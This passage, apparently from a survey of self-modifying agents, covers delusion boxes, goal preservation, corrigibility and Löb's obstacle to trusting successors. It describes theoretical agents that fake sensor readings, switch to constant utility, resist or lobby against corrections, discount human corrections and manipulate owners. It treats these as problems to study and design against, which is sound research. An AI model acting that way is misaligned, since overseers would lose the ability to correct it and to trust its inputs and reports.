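The offer differs for each agent. If the prediction seeker accepts, the world becomes easy to predict, but by the time it understands the offer, it may already know the world well enough to predict it. For the knowledge seeker, the world becomes complicated only after the operation. This agent resists the delusion box but accepts the offer, even though the operation will leave it too simple to choose what to investigate.

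The offer also undermines the usual way of judging learners, which compares their choices with those of an informed agent that has the same history. If the learner turns itself into a simpleton at the first step, the informed agent has to do the same. Both then always choose action 0, so the learner counts as optimal. Orseau and Ring try comparing the learner with an informed agent that keeps its program, which holds the learner responsible for its mistakes after the change. No reward seeker can then be optimal everywhere, because one that never accepts loses reward when the offer is genuine, and one that ever accepts may get no reward from then on if the offer is false. They found no standard free of problems.

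An environment could reproduce the offer without any readable code. It would wait for the agent to accept, then treat every later action as 0. AIXI would assign this environment the same value as the original offer. The Simpleton Gambit by itself is therefore weak evidence that self-modification needs different mathematics.

### When the environment can write the code

Ring and Orseau next combine the delusion box with an environment that can read and change the agent's program. The agent can now die in the sense that something else replaces its code. This differs from death modelled as missing probability because percepts and rewards continue to arrive.

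A survival agent serves as a standard of comparison. Its utility at each step is 1 if its program is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. The simpleton offer makes no sense for this agent, because accepting it means changing the program, and the agent gets utility only while the program is unchanged.

They then argue that an optimal reward seeker with a delusion box behaves exactly as the optimal survival agent does. Suppose both agents look 100 steps ahead and have two places to hide. Both expect the environment to leave their code intact for 60 of those steps in the first place and 80 in the second. The survival agent values the two places at 60 and 80. The reward seeker keeps the box set to 1 while its code is intact and gets nothing afterwards, so it assigns the same values, and deliveries no longer affect its choice.

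The argument covers a special case, and each of its conditions matters.

| Condition | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The agent knows its environment | It might not find the box, or might misjudge a danger |
| The box works and costs nothing to use | The agent might have to earn ordinary rewards first |
| The only possible programs are the original and one simpleton | Some other program might also keep the reward at 1 |
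| The simpleton sets the box to show a reward of 0 | The agent would lose nothing by being replaced |
| The rest of the percept also contains the true reward | Faking the reward could hide information the agent needs to stay safe |
| Both agents have the same horizon | They might disagree about early and late dangers |

Suppose a third option is a new program that keeps the box at 1 for all 100 steps. The reward seeker values this at 100 and takes it, while the survival agent values it at 0. So the reward seeker guards its code like a survival agent in one world but gives it up in another, as it did when it accepted the simpleton offer. It protects its code only as far as its rewards depend on that code, which supports the view that survival is a means to reward.

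Ring and Orseau present their claims as "statements" with "arguments" instead of theorems with proofs. They first define the survival agent's utility by its code at the current step, but their equivalence argument uses the code one step earlier. This mismatch is easy to fix. Their suggestion that a learning reward seeker should behave like a survival agent in the limit is harder to defend, because Orseau had already shown that AIXI can stop exploring before it learns to act optimally.

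When the environment can write their code, the goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace their percepts to get full utility, but then they can't see what threatens them. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal seeker might first make itself safe, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the delusion box. The knowledge seeker has to survive in order to learn, but it doesn't turn into a survival agent, because survival alone teaches it nothing.

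### Why the survival agent stops exploring

A survival agent has some reason to explore, because understanding a danger can help the agent avoid it. But exploration can also reduce the agent's utility if the environment responds by modifying the agent's code. Ring and Orseau describe a world where action 1 is safe, and action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. The agent loses one unit of utility each time it takes action 0.

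Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it is in this world. In the remaining 1% of cases, trying action 0 would reveal a shelter that adds 50 steps to its expected survival. Trying it has an expected gain of 0.5 and an expected loss of 0.99, so the agent doesn't try it and so gets no new evidence. If action 0 stops being harmful the next day, the agent never finds out, and it may later die because it lacks the shelter.

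Orseau made the same argument against AIXI, but about losing reward rather than having its program deleted. Making survival the goal therefore does not make the agent explore. An agent that values only its original code has, if anything, less to gain from taking risks.

### Scoring the inferred world

Hibbard's reply to the delusion box changes what the utility function measures. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, he proposes that the agent first infer a model of the environment from its history, and then compute its utility from the state of that model. A simple version is

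$$u(h)=\sum_s P(s\mid h)\,v(s),$$

where $s$ is a possible state of the world, $P(s\mid h)$ is the probability the agent gives it after the history $h$, and $v(s)$ is the designer's score for that state.

Suppose a robot has to make sure that a door is locked, but can check the lock only through a sensor. There is a 20% chance that the door is already locked. If it is unlocked, turning the key locks it 90% of the time, so turning the key raises the chance that the door is locked to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 92%. The robot can instead make its sensor always read "locked".

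| Action | Chance that the sensor reads "locked" | Chance that the door is locked |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the key | 92% | 92% |
| Override the sensor | 100% | 20% |

A robot tasked with locking a door will override its door sensor to read "locked" if it scores outcomes by the sensor's readings. If it instead scores the inferred state of the door, it turns the key, because it infers that an overridden sensor would read "locked" whether or not the door was locked, and so would give no new information about the door.

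The second robot can still override its sensor by mistake. If it wrongly believed, with 95% confidence, that the override command locked the door remotely, it would expect a 96% chance of a locked door and would send the command. This is an ordinary error about the world, which evidence can correct. The first robot, however, would override its sensor even if it understood exactly what the command did.

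Hibbard's proposal requires the designer to describe a locked door before the agent has learned any model, in terms that the agent can later match to some structure in the model. Hibbard accepts that such a description contains assumptions about the environment, so the method can't work in arbitrary environments. He expects it to work for agents that people design to act in the physical world. This restriction is reasonable for a robot but serious for a theory of universal intelligence, because AIXI's prior includes many environments that contain nothing like a door.

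The agent might also satisfy the description without doing the task. If the score depends on whether the owner is satisfied, the robot could manipulate the owner, and its model would correctly show a satisfied owner. Hutter had already discussed agents that corrupt the source of their rewards. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* addresses this problem separately, with agents that learn models of their own calculations of future value.

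Mathematically, Hibbard's utility is still a score for histories, because the history determines the probabilities $P(s\mid h)$. The history also includes the agent's actions, so if the robot overrides its sensor, the override is part of the history and can lower the score. Expected utility and backward planning are unchanged.

However, it now matters where the score is computed. If the environment computed the same score and sent it as a reward at the last step, the reward would pass through the delusion box, where the agent could change it. Hibbard's agent avoids this only by computing the score itself. This puts the objective in the agent's own code, so anything that can rewrite the code can also rewrite the objective.

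## Whether an agent keeps its own objective

Suppose the courier robot scores its own deliveries, and someone plans to replace its list of offices to visit with a list of offices to avoid. The robot can predict that after the change it would stay away from the offices and deliver fewer parcels. That outcome is worse by its present scoring, so the robot has a reason to prevent the change, even though nobody told it to value its list.

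The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument informally in 2008. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) summarises it: an agent is more likely to reach its goal if its future versions pursue the same goal, so any sufficiently intelligent system will have a drive to preserve its goal. If this is right, a model needs no separate term for preserving the objective, because preservation follows from maximisation, just as the delivery machine drove slowly without any reward for staying intact.

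Hibbard gave an early formal version in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proving that an optimal agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain in value will change neither its utility function nor its discount. Hibbard notes that this agrees with Schmidhuber, whose Gödel machine rewrites its utility function only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its current utility function. Judging changes by the current function is essential, because an agent that judges them in some other way may give up its objective willingly.

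### Three ways to judge a change

In Everitt and colleagues' model, each action has one part that affects the world and another that sets the agent's utility function $u_{t+1}$ for the next step. To keep its current utility function, the agent chooses $u_{t+1}=u_t$. The model lets the agent adopt any utility function at any step, which exaggerates what a real agent could do. The exaggeration is deliberate, because an agent that declines harmful changes when it has every option will also decline them when it has only a few.

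To value an action, the agent needs a utility function to score future steps and a prediction of how it will act at those steps. Everitt and colleagues define three types of agent that differ in these respects.

| Agent | What scores a future step | What it expects to choose future actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have by then | Its present policy |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy |
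| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will have by then |

If $Q$ is the value of an action at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the definitions are

$$\begin{aligned}Q^{\text{hedonistic}}&=\mathbb{E}\bigl[u_{t+1}+\gamma V^{\pi}\bigr],\\ Q^{\text{ignorant}}&=\mathbb{E}\bigl[u_t+\gamma V^{\pi}\bigr],\\ Q^{\text{realistic}}&=\mathbb{E}\bigl[u_t+\gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}\bigr].\end{aligned}$$

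Here $V^{\pi}$ is the value of all later steps if the present policy $\pi$ keeps choosing the actions, and $V^{\pi_{t+1}}$ is their value if the next policy takes over. For the ignorant and realistic agents, $u_t$ also scores every later step in $V$.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess agent that discovers a bug in its text interface, where a certain command sets its utility function to 1 whatever happens on the board. Suppose the courier robot can also switch to a utility function that is always 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 10. The robot's original utility function gives 0.5 for each step it spends delivering and 0 for each step it is idle. The robot still makes its delivery during the step in which it switches. Afterwards all actions are equally good under the new function, and we assume that the robot stays idle.

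| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of switching | Choice | Result by the original utility function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Switch | 0.5 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either | 5 or 0.5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 | Keep | 5 |

The hedonistic agent switches to a constant utility function because it then expects the maximum score at every later step. Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy has a higher value for this agent than one that always selects that function. The result still holds if the agent correctly predicts its later actions. In the worst case they consider, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep receiving its scores, and it may be hard for people to stop. Alternatively, it might not care whether anyone switches it off.

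The ignorant agent expects to keep delivering after the switch, so it sees no difference between the two options. Designers who assume that an agent's actions can never affect the agent itself will typically build this type. It has no incentive to change its objective, but it may do so by accident.

Only the realistic agent behaves as Omohundro predicted. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts acts optimally by the original utility function, at least in the histories that actually occur. To see why, suppose the agent adopted a successor policy that would act badly after some percept. Keeping its present policy would be better after that percept and at least as good after every other. The successor would have a lower expected value, so an optimal agent would not have adopted it.

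The proof works only if the agent gives that percept a positive probability. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) therefore states that the result holds only with probability 1, because an agent loses nothing in expectation by adopting a successor that fails after an impossible percept. The correction is small because Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent considers every percept possible.

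A realistic agent can still make harmless changes to itself, such as switching to faster code that chooses the same actions. This is an advantage over penalising every self-modification in the utility function, which would also discourage useful changes.

The theorem covers the utility function but not its inputs, so a realistic agent that maximises reward may still use a delusion box. For example, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their chess agent might change the chess program to give high rewards without a win.

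### A reward function inside the universe

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the world does not respond to an agent's changes to itself. The simpleton offer breaks this assumption because it rewards the agent for changing its program. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) drops the assumption and contrasts two places to put the reward function in a model.

A model can place an agent's reward function outside the universe, where no event can alter it. Holtman calls such a reward function "Platonic". An agent with a Platonic reward function makes no effort to protect it, because it is safe whatever the agent does. Most models in the field, including AIXI, use Platonic reward functions.

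The other is inside the universe, as part of the world state. A state then consists of a reward function $r$ and everything else, $x$. People, accidents and the agent's own actions can all replace $r$ with another function $s$, and the agent will then maximise $s$. Holtman defines the value of a state $rx$ as

$$V(r_c,rx)=\sum_{sy}p(rx,\pi^*(rx),sy)\,\bigl[r_c(rx,sy)+\gamma V(r_c,sy)\bigr],$$

where $p$ is the probability that the agent's action leads to the next state $sy$, and $r_c$ is the reward function the agent has when it makes the decision. The reward function stored in each state determines what the agent will do there, while $r_c$ determines how much the results are worth now. This agent is therefore realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense.

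Holtman tests such agents in a simulated car factory that can build ten cars per step. At first, a petrol car is worth 2 and an electric car 1, so the agent builds petrol cars. In one test, the agent can change the reward for an electric car during this period. It is indifferent to changing the reward to 0.5 or 1.5, because it would still build petrol cars. It refuses to change it to 2 or more, because it might then build electric cars, which are worth less under its current reward function. So the agent protects its reward function only from changes that could affect its behaviour.

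The agent will also delete part of its reward function if it is offered enough in return. In another simulation, a visitor offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes one term from the function. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six. Holtman then adds a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, and the agent refuses 5,004 cars but accepts 5,006.

The penalty makes preserving the reward function a goal in its own right, which has drawbacks similar to those of making survival the goal. Holtman warns that a very high penalty would lead the agent to devote extensive resources to protecting its reward function from giant meteorites. The penalty also makes the agent vulnerable to extortion. If an attacker demands two petrol cars, worth 4, and threatens to alter the reward function otherwise, the agent does better in expectation by handing over the cars whenever it thinks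 the threat has more than a 1 in 2,500 chance of being genuine.

Without the penalty, the agent protects its objective only when doing so scores better by that objective. The simulation therefore limits Omohundro's argument without contradicting it. A maximiser has a reason to preserve its objective, but another reason can outweigh it. In some universes the agent cannot protect its objective, and Holtman gives the example of an unstoppable weasel that chews through the agent's wiring.

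Holtman's model still leaves the rest of the agent's computation outside the universe, so events can change $r$ but not the rule that the agent judges the future by its current reward function.

### Small errors in choosing a successor

A real agent won't maximise perfectly. Tětek and colleagues use Everitt and colleagues' model to study an agent whose choices may fall short of the best expected value by at most a small margin $\varepsilon$.

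Suppose a robot gets a utility of 1 for each step it works, with a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$ and a margin of $\varepsilon=0.1$. The best possible value is 10. The robot is considering a series of successors that would work for 44 steps and then do nothing forever. At the start, the lost work has a discounted value of $10\times0.9^{44}$, or about 0.097. This is less than $\varepsilon$, so the robot may adopt the first of these successors. At step 45, however, it loses the full 10 it could have earned from then on.

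In general, a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start. The agent can overlook the loss if this is no more than $\varepsilon$, so Tětek and colleagues' bound on the expected loss is

$$\text{loss from step }t\text{ onwards}\;\le\;\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

In the example, the bound is 0.1 at step 1, about 0.8 at step 21 and about 6.8 at step 41, and it reaches the maximum of 10 at step 45. Tětek and colleagues prove that an agent can come within a factor of $\gamma$ of this bound. A robot that has the same margin at every step but can't modify itself never loses more than 0.1 of the value still available, because it has to make an acceptable choice at each step. The self-modifying robot has let something else make its later choices.

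The bound is an average over possible histories, so it also allows rare disasters. Suppose the robot adopts a successor that stops working for good if a certain percept arrives at the first step, which has a 1% chance of happening. The lost future would be worth 9 at the start, so the expected loss is 0.09, again within the margin.

Neither choice is a serious mistake by the robot's own discounted standard. The damage at step 45 goes unnoticed for the same reason that a geometric agent accepts a crusher that arrives late enough. Tětek and colleagues point out that the damage matters if designers care about the long term and added the discount only to make planning manageable. A smaller $\gamma$ allows faster deterioration.

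Errors of knowledge do not grow in this way. If an agent maximises perfectly but misjudges the utility of each step by up to 0.01, its loss from any step onwards is at most $2\times0.01\times10=0.2$. If its probabilities for the next percept are off by up to one percentage point, the bound on this loss is about 1.65. The mistake does not compound because the agent rejects any successor that is worse by its slightly mistaken standard.

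The result from Tětek and colleagues shows that almost perfect maximisation is not enough to preserve an objective over a long period. They analyse the worst case with a fixed limit on errors, and don't claim that a typical agent would deteriorate exponentially.

### Keeping the objective but losing the ability to learn

An agent can also damage the way it learns while keeping its utility function unchanged. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study agents that change their own learning methods whenever they can prove that the change immediately raises their utility on the available evidence.

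In one of their examples, an agent sorts points on a line into two classes according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative there. It can raise the degree of the polynomial to fit its data better. A polynomial of degree 9 can fit any labels on ten different points, even labels chosen by tossing a coin. With such random labels, the agent would get all ten points right but have only an even chance of getting an eleventh right. If its utility depends on how well it fits the points it has seen, each increase in degree can look like an improvement while making the results less informative about new points.

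Statisticians measure this flexibility with the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of predictors can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree $d$ on a line, it is $d+1$. Wang and colleagues prove that the collection of all predictors an agent's rule for modifying itself could ever lead to is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Learnable here means that some fixed number of examples is enough, whatever the source of the data. The collection can be unlearnable even if each class of predictors along the way is small, because many small classes can together contain every possible labelling.

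They propose two checks on any change. The new predictor must do better on separate test data by a set margin, beyond what sampling error could explain, and it must belong to a family of limited capacity that the designer fixed in advance. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least the margin. If the error starts at 30%, the lowest achievable error is 10% and the margin is 2 percentage points, the agent can make at most ten changes.

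But the agent may have a reason to loosen the checks, because they block changes that would raise its utility. Wang and colleagues say that the checks must either stay fixed or also apply to changes to the checks themselves. The researchers don't claim to have solved this regress.

This conflict between utility and learning is weaker evidence against expected utility than it may seem. It arises because the agent uses limited evidence to judge a change by its immediate effect. A realistic agent with the same utility function could reject the change if it foresaw its later errors. In the result where an agent destroys its ability to learn, Wang and colleagues assume that its utility directly rewards greater capacity.

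In a later paper by the same researchers, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), the agent's objective can itself change. The paper describes a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections. If the corrections reduce its expected utility, it may gradually give them less weight. It would still do its task well, and people might notice the change only when they tried to correct it.

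Their experiment is only a small illustration. They trained one classifier for a limited time and another for longer, then gave both the same corrections. The average gain in accuracy was 0.0050 for the first and 0.0044 for the second, with reported spreads of 0.0039 and 0.0033. The difference between the gains is small compared with the spreads, and neither classifier modified itself.

### Objectives that are meant to change

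Designers may want to correct a mistake in an agent's objective, or to have the agent learn its objective from people. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent resists corrections to its utility function and, if that function is supposed to change as it learns, has an incentive to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. It may also remove any exploration its designers added, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

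A small calculation shows why an agent that can learn its objective might choose not to. Suppose the robot has one parcel to deliver tomorrow. There is a 60% chance that the owner wants it left at the door and a 40% chance that it should go on a desk. The robot's present utility function therefore assigns 0.6 to the door and 0.4 to the desk. If the robot asks, its utility function tomorrow will assign 1 to the place the owner names and 0 to the other.

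Today's utility function assigns 0.6 to leaving the parcel at the door without asking. If the robot asks, it will deliver to the door with probability 0.6 and to the desk with probability 0.4, so asking has an expected utility of $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52$ under today's function. The robot therefore avoids asking.

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed agents that learn their utility function from experience. They can avoid this problem by treating the choice between utility functions as uncertainty about a fixed standard. If $P(U\mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function after the complete history $h$, the agent maximises the expected value of

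$$u'(h)=\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h).$$

The robot now expects to score 1 if it asks, because it will deliver to the right place whichever answer it gets. It still expects 0.6 if it doesn't ask, so it asks. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the same distinction between changes that belong to the agent's definition and changes that the agent chooses in order to gain utility. It describes Dewey's proposal as equivalent to a single utility function that does not evolve.

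So a value learner needs no new mathematics, since $u'$ is an ordinary score for histories. But the designer has to supply the rule $P(U\mid h)$ for inferring the objective from experience, and a poor rule can reward manipulation. Suppose thieves take half the parcels that the robot leaves at the door, while deliveries to the desk always succeed. Asking honestly has an expected score of $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times1=0.7$. If the rule treats every answer as true, pressuring the owner to say "desk" raises the expected score to 1. If the rule treats an answer given under pressure as no evidence, pressuring the owner leaves an expected score of only 0.4 for the desk and 0.3 for the door, so the robot does better to ask honestly. Holtman mentions the same danger in learning agents, which may manipulate people into removing limits on what the agents can do.

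Holtman's own method allows people to correct an agent without relying on it to learn. In the car factory, people come to dislike petrol cars, and they press a button after which each petrol car counts as −2. The uncorrected agent foresees the loss and diverts some of its production into lobbying to delay the button. Holtman's correction pays the agent a one-off sum at the press, equal to

$$V(\text{old objective})-V(\text{new objective}).$$

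Suppose the factory runs forever with $\gamma=0.9$. Ten petrol cars per step are worth 200 in total by the old objective, and ten electric cars per step are worth 100 by the new one. When people press the button, the agent receives a bonus of 100, so its total is 200 either way. In Holtman's simulations, the corrected agent stops lobbying. It also has a reason to protect the part of its reward function that applies after the press, as long as people might press the button.

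A weakness of indifference is that the agent wouldn't mind pressing or disabling the button if it could do so without using resources, so designers need to ensure that interfering with the button uses them up. The correction is still part of a reward function, and the agent still maximises an expected sum. Holtman adds a rule that fixes the relative weight of the two objectives, so that the agent has no incentive under either the old objective or the new one to influence when the change happens.

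### A new model of the world

An agent may be unable to keep its objective even if nobody interferes with it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that must maintain a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its utility function has not changed, but the agent can no longer apply it to the states in its new model.

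AIXI avoids this problem because its objective depends only on percepts, and the set of possible percepts stays the same when its model of the world changes. De Blanc, like Hibbard, wants a utility function about the world instead.

De Blanc's solution is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one and then apply the old utility function:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{s'}\phi(s'\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(s').$$

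Here $\phi(s'\mid s)$ is the probability that the new state $s$ corresponds to the old state $s'$. To find $\phi$, de Blanc also looks for a translation in the opposite direction. If an agent starts in either model, translates a state into the other, predicts the result of an action there and translates that result back, its prediction should be as close as possible to the one the starting model gives directly. The two models should also predict similar observations.

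De Blanc gives the example of an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and can see when it reaches either end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. The best translation from ten runs of a search program matches each end to the corresponding old end, and matches the new middle place to each of the old inner places with a probability of about one half. The right-hand end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and the other places a utility of 0, as one would expect.

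The answer is less obvious if the agent's original objective was to stand in the second place from the left. The same translation gives a utility of 1 to the second place in the new corridor and about 0.5 to the middle one. Whether the middle place should get that much utility depends on what the designer wanted, which we can't determine from the similarity of the two models.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and becomes impractical for large ones. The agent also cannot use Omohundro's argument to choose a translation, because to compare two translations by their results, it would need a utility function that already applied to the new model.

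### Whose standard judges the change

Expected utility can describe every agent in this section that chooses its own changes, including the hedonistic one. If a history also records the agent's changes to its utility function, we can score each step by the utility function the agent chose at that step. This scoring rule is a fixed utility function over the longer histories, and the hedonistic agent maximises it and never gives it up. Whether the courier robot abandons its objective when it switches to permanent full marks therefore depends on which function we regard as its objective, and the axioms of expected utility don't determine that.

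If a designer makes an agent judge outcomes by its present utility function, and the agent plans well, it needs no further mathematics to decide whether to keep its objective. It predicts its future objectives as it would predict the charge in a battery, and it protects its present objective to the extent that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. This supports Omohundro's argument only if the agent foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present utility function.

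If the objective is meant to change, somebody has to choose another standard. A value learner needs a rule for what counts as evidence about the right objective, and Holtman's agent needs an exchange rate between the old objective and the new one. Both fit into an ordinary utility function once a designer has specified them. A change of world model requires more, because the agent needs its objective translated into the new model's terms before it can calculate expected utility.

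All these models also label the objective in advance, as $u_t$ or $r$, so, like Orseau and Ring's model, they provide no way to identify a program's goal from its code.

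## Whether an agent can reason about itself and its successors

An agent that judges changes by its present utility function will protect its objective only if it can predict what its successors would do. In the models of Everitt and colleagues and of Holtman, that prediction is built into the equations. An agent that had to make the prediction itself would need a model of its own reasoning, which AIXI lacks.

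### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

Every hypothesis in AIXI's prior is a computer program that produces percepts. A program that described a room containing an AIXI robot would have to compute AIXI's actions exactly, which no program can do.

AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, is also not among the programs it searches. It searches only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per action. With $l=20$ and $t=1{,}000$ there are about two million such programs, so AIXItl needs around two billion steps to choose each action, far more than the limit of 1,000.

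This difficulty is worse for real agents. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent smaller than its world can't store even one complete hypothesis about it. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning starts from complete hypotheses and discards those that the evidence contradicts, so such an agent needs some other way to learn.

### AIXI inside a robot

Critics of AIXI use a small trading game to illustrate this gap. A robot carries cargo worth \$1 and meets a trader whose cargo is worth \$100. The trader will swap only if it can see that the robot will keep its side of the deal. The trader can't simulate the robot's whole program, so it inspects the first eight registers of the robot's memory and trades only if they contain a short program that clearly drops the cargo.

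A simple hard-coded robot can win this game, but a robot that runs AIXItl never does, however long it trains, because AIXItl controls only its output register and the trader looks at the registers that hold its code. The game rewards any robot that can put the right code in its registers, unlike Orseau and Ring's environment, which penalises one particular agent.

The critics' other game doesn't require readable code. The robot and the trader each get 2 if both cooperate. The robot could get 3 by exploiting the trader, but finding the exploit takes so much computation that the robot's processor heats up. If the trader notices the heat, it refuses to cooperate and both get 1. AIXItl searches through a vast number of programs before every action, so its processor is always hot and it gets 1, whereas a robot that could decide to compute less would get 2.

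In the online debate that followed, one commenter replied that AIXI can learn the relevant facts anyway, using Solomonoff's method of updating beliefs. Suppose the robot has a camera and the room has a mirror. AIXI's hypotheses include programs that simulate a room containing a robot whose processor runs a close approximation to AIXI. These programs predict the camera images well, so they gain weight. AIXI can learn in this way that a laser would cut the robot in half, and what the room would look like afterwards.

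The critics didn't dispute that the updating rule can learn such facts, but they objected to how AIXI uses them. Every hypothesis AIXI considers treats its actions as inputs from outside the simulated room, so it plans actions for after the processor has melted. Like the agent that saw no reason to keep its memory card away from a magnet, it would not protect the code on that processor unless it had survived similar faults and lost reward.

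As a workaround, another commenter suggested that AIXItl could output a complete program, which the robot would run to the end before restoring AIXItl from a backup. This would let the robot fill its registers with whatever code the trader wanted to see. So a machine running AIXItl can rewrite its own code, at least temporarily. But AIXItl still wouldn't recognise the backup as itself and would have no reason to protect it.

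### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine starts with a complete description of itself. Its initial program has a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and a proof searcher, which looks for proofs that some rewrite of the program would be useful. The program also contains the six groups of axioms that the proofs start from.

| Axioms | What they describe |
|---|---|
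| Hardware | How the machine's memory changes from one cycle to the next |
| Reward | The costs of computing and acting, and the value of particular inputs |
| Environment | What is known about how inputs depend on the machine's outputs |
| Uncertainty and strings | Arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings of bits |
| Initial state | The contents of memory at the start, including the program itself |
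| Utility | The overall goal, such as expected total reward over the machine's life |

A program can contain its own description without circularity, just as a program can print its own text. The machine can also read part of its memory while running and use what it finds as a theorem. Reading can change the contents being read. For example, the pointer that marks the current instruction moves while the reading routine runs. The machine therefore first checks whether the contents would stay the same.

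The machine rewrites itself when it has proved a statement of the form

$$u(\text{switch to the new program at } t_1)\;>\;u(\text{keep the old program and go on searching at } t_1).$$

The time $t_1$ lies slightly in the future, because checking the proof and making the switch take time. The new program may replace everything except a few parts of memory that the hardware reserves. It may even delete the proof searcher.

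The machine searches for proofs by running short programs that write them, giving each program time in proportion to its prior probability. In phase $i$, a program with probability $P$ gets $2^iP$ steps, if that is at least one. A program with probability 1/8 therefore gets 1 step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10.

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal in the sense that switching now is worth more than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. Suppose the old program would earn 10 if it never changed, and the searcher has found a rewrite that would earn 12. If more searching would soon lead to a rewrite worth 14, continuing the search is worth nearly 14, so the machine can't prove that it should switch to the rewrite worth 12.

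This result is nearly true by definition, since the machine switches only after proving exactly this comparison. The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent. Strictly speaking, they must also be true, because a consistent description of the hardware can still be wrong.

The main limitation is that the machine ignores every improvement it can't prove useful. Such a proof doesn't require exact utilities, and it may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the time needed to install the change. But any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and these may include the usefulness of many changes. Schmidhuber replies that if a rewrite can't be proved useful, people can't do much either. That reply seems to overlook testing, which is how engineers mostly improve programs.

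*Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, studies recent approximations to the Gödel machine, in which coding agents edit their own code and keep a family tree of the results. Earlier systems of this kind extended the branches that scored best on programming tests. The paper finds that an agent's test score is an unreliable guide to its potential for further self-improvement, and so to which version to build on. A Gödel machine would avoid this mistake, because the value of a rewrite includes all the later rewrites it makes possible, but the machine would have to prove that value.

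The Gödel machine comes closer than AIXI to modelling an agent together with its objective. Its utility axioms are stored in its memory, so it can reason about changing them. But it doesn't discover or form its goal, which Schmidhuber describes elsewhere as an "arbitrary user-defined utility function". The axioms can also define the goal in terms of the machine's inputs. In one of his examples, the total reward goes up by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. A machine with that axiom has the same reason to fake its inputs as a reward seeker with a delusion box.

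### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Before a machine of this kind can replace its proof searcher with a better one, it has to show that the new searcher's decisions will be good, even though it can't foresee them in detail. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call this problem Vingean reflection and list it among four problems in designing highly reliable agents. According to the forum page *Tiling agents*, an agent "tiles" if it can create similar or slightly better versions of itself that do the same in turn.

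In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle to tiling for agents that act only on proofs. It comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let $T$ be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and let $\Box P$ stand for the statement "$T$ proves $P$". The symbol $\vdash$ means "proves". Löb's theorem is

$$\text{if}\quad T\vdash(\Box P\rightarrow P),\quad\text{then}\quad T\vdash P.$$

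By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$ is true" only for statements $P$ that it can already prove. If $P$ is a falsehood such as $0=1$, the quoted sentence is equivalent to "$T$ never proves $0=1$", which means that $T$ is consistent. This case gives Gödel's result that a consistent $T$ can't prove its own consistency.

Suppose a parent robot designs a successor to drive through a city the parent has never seen. Each robot takes an action only after proving in $T$ that the action is safe. Let $S(b)$ be the statement that action $b$ is safe. The parent reasons as follows.

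1. The successor's code makes it take $b$ only if it has found a proof of $S(b)$. The parent can read this code, so it can prove "if the successor does $b$, then $\Box S(b)$".
2. To approve the successor, the parent needs "if the successor does $b$, then $S(b)$".
3. The missing link is $\Box S(b)\rightarrow S(b)$, which says that a proof of safety in $T$ guarantees safety.
4. By Löb's theorem, the parent can prove this link only if it can already prove $S(b)$.

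The parent would therefore have to prove, before building the successor, that every action the successor might take is safe. A parent that could do this would have little need for the successor. Someone who believes that $T$ proves only true statements can conclude that the successor is safe, but the parent can't turn that belief into a proof in $T$.

A partial remedy is to give the parent a stronger system. Let $T_1$ be $T$ with the added assumption that everything $T$ proves is true, let $T_2$ add the same assumption about $T_1$, and so on. A robot that uses $T_3$ can approve a successor that uses $T_2$, because $T_3$ assumes that everything $T_2$ proves is true. But each successor has a weaker system than its parent. After three successions the system is $T$ again, and the robot that uses it can't approve a successor by this method. Starting with a stronger system, such as $T_{1000}$,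 only delays this.

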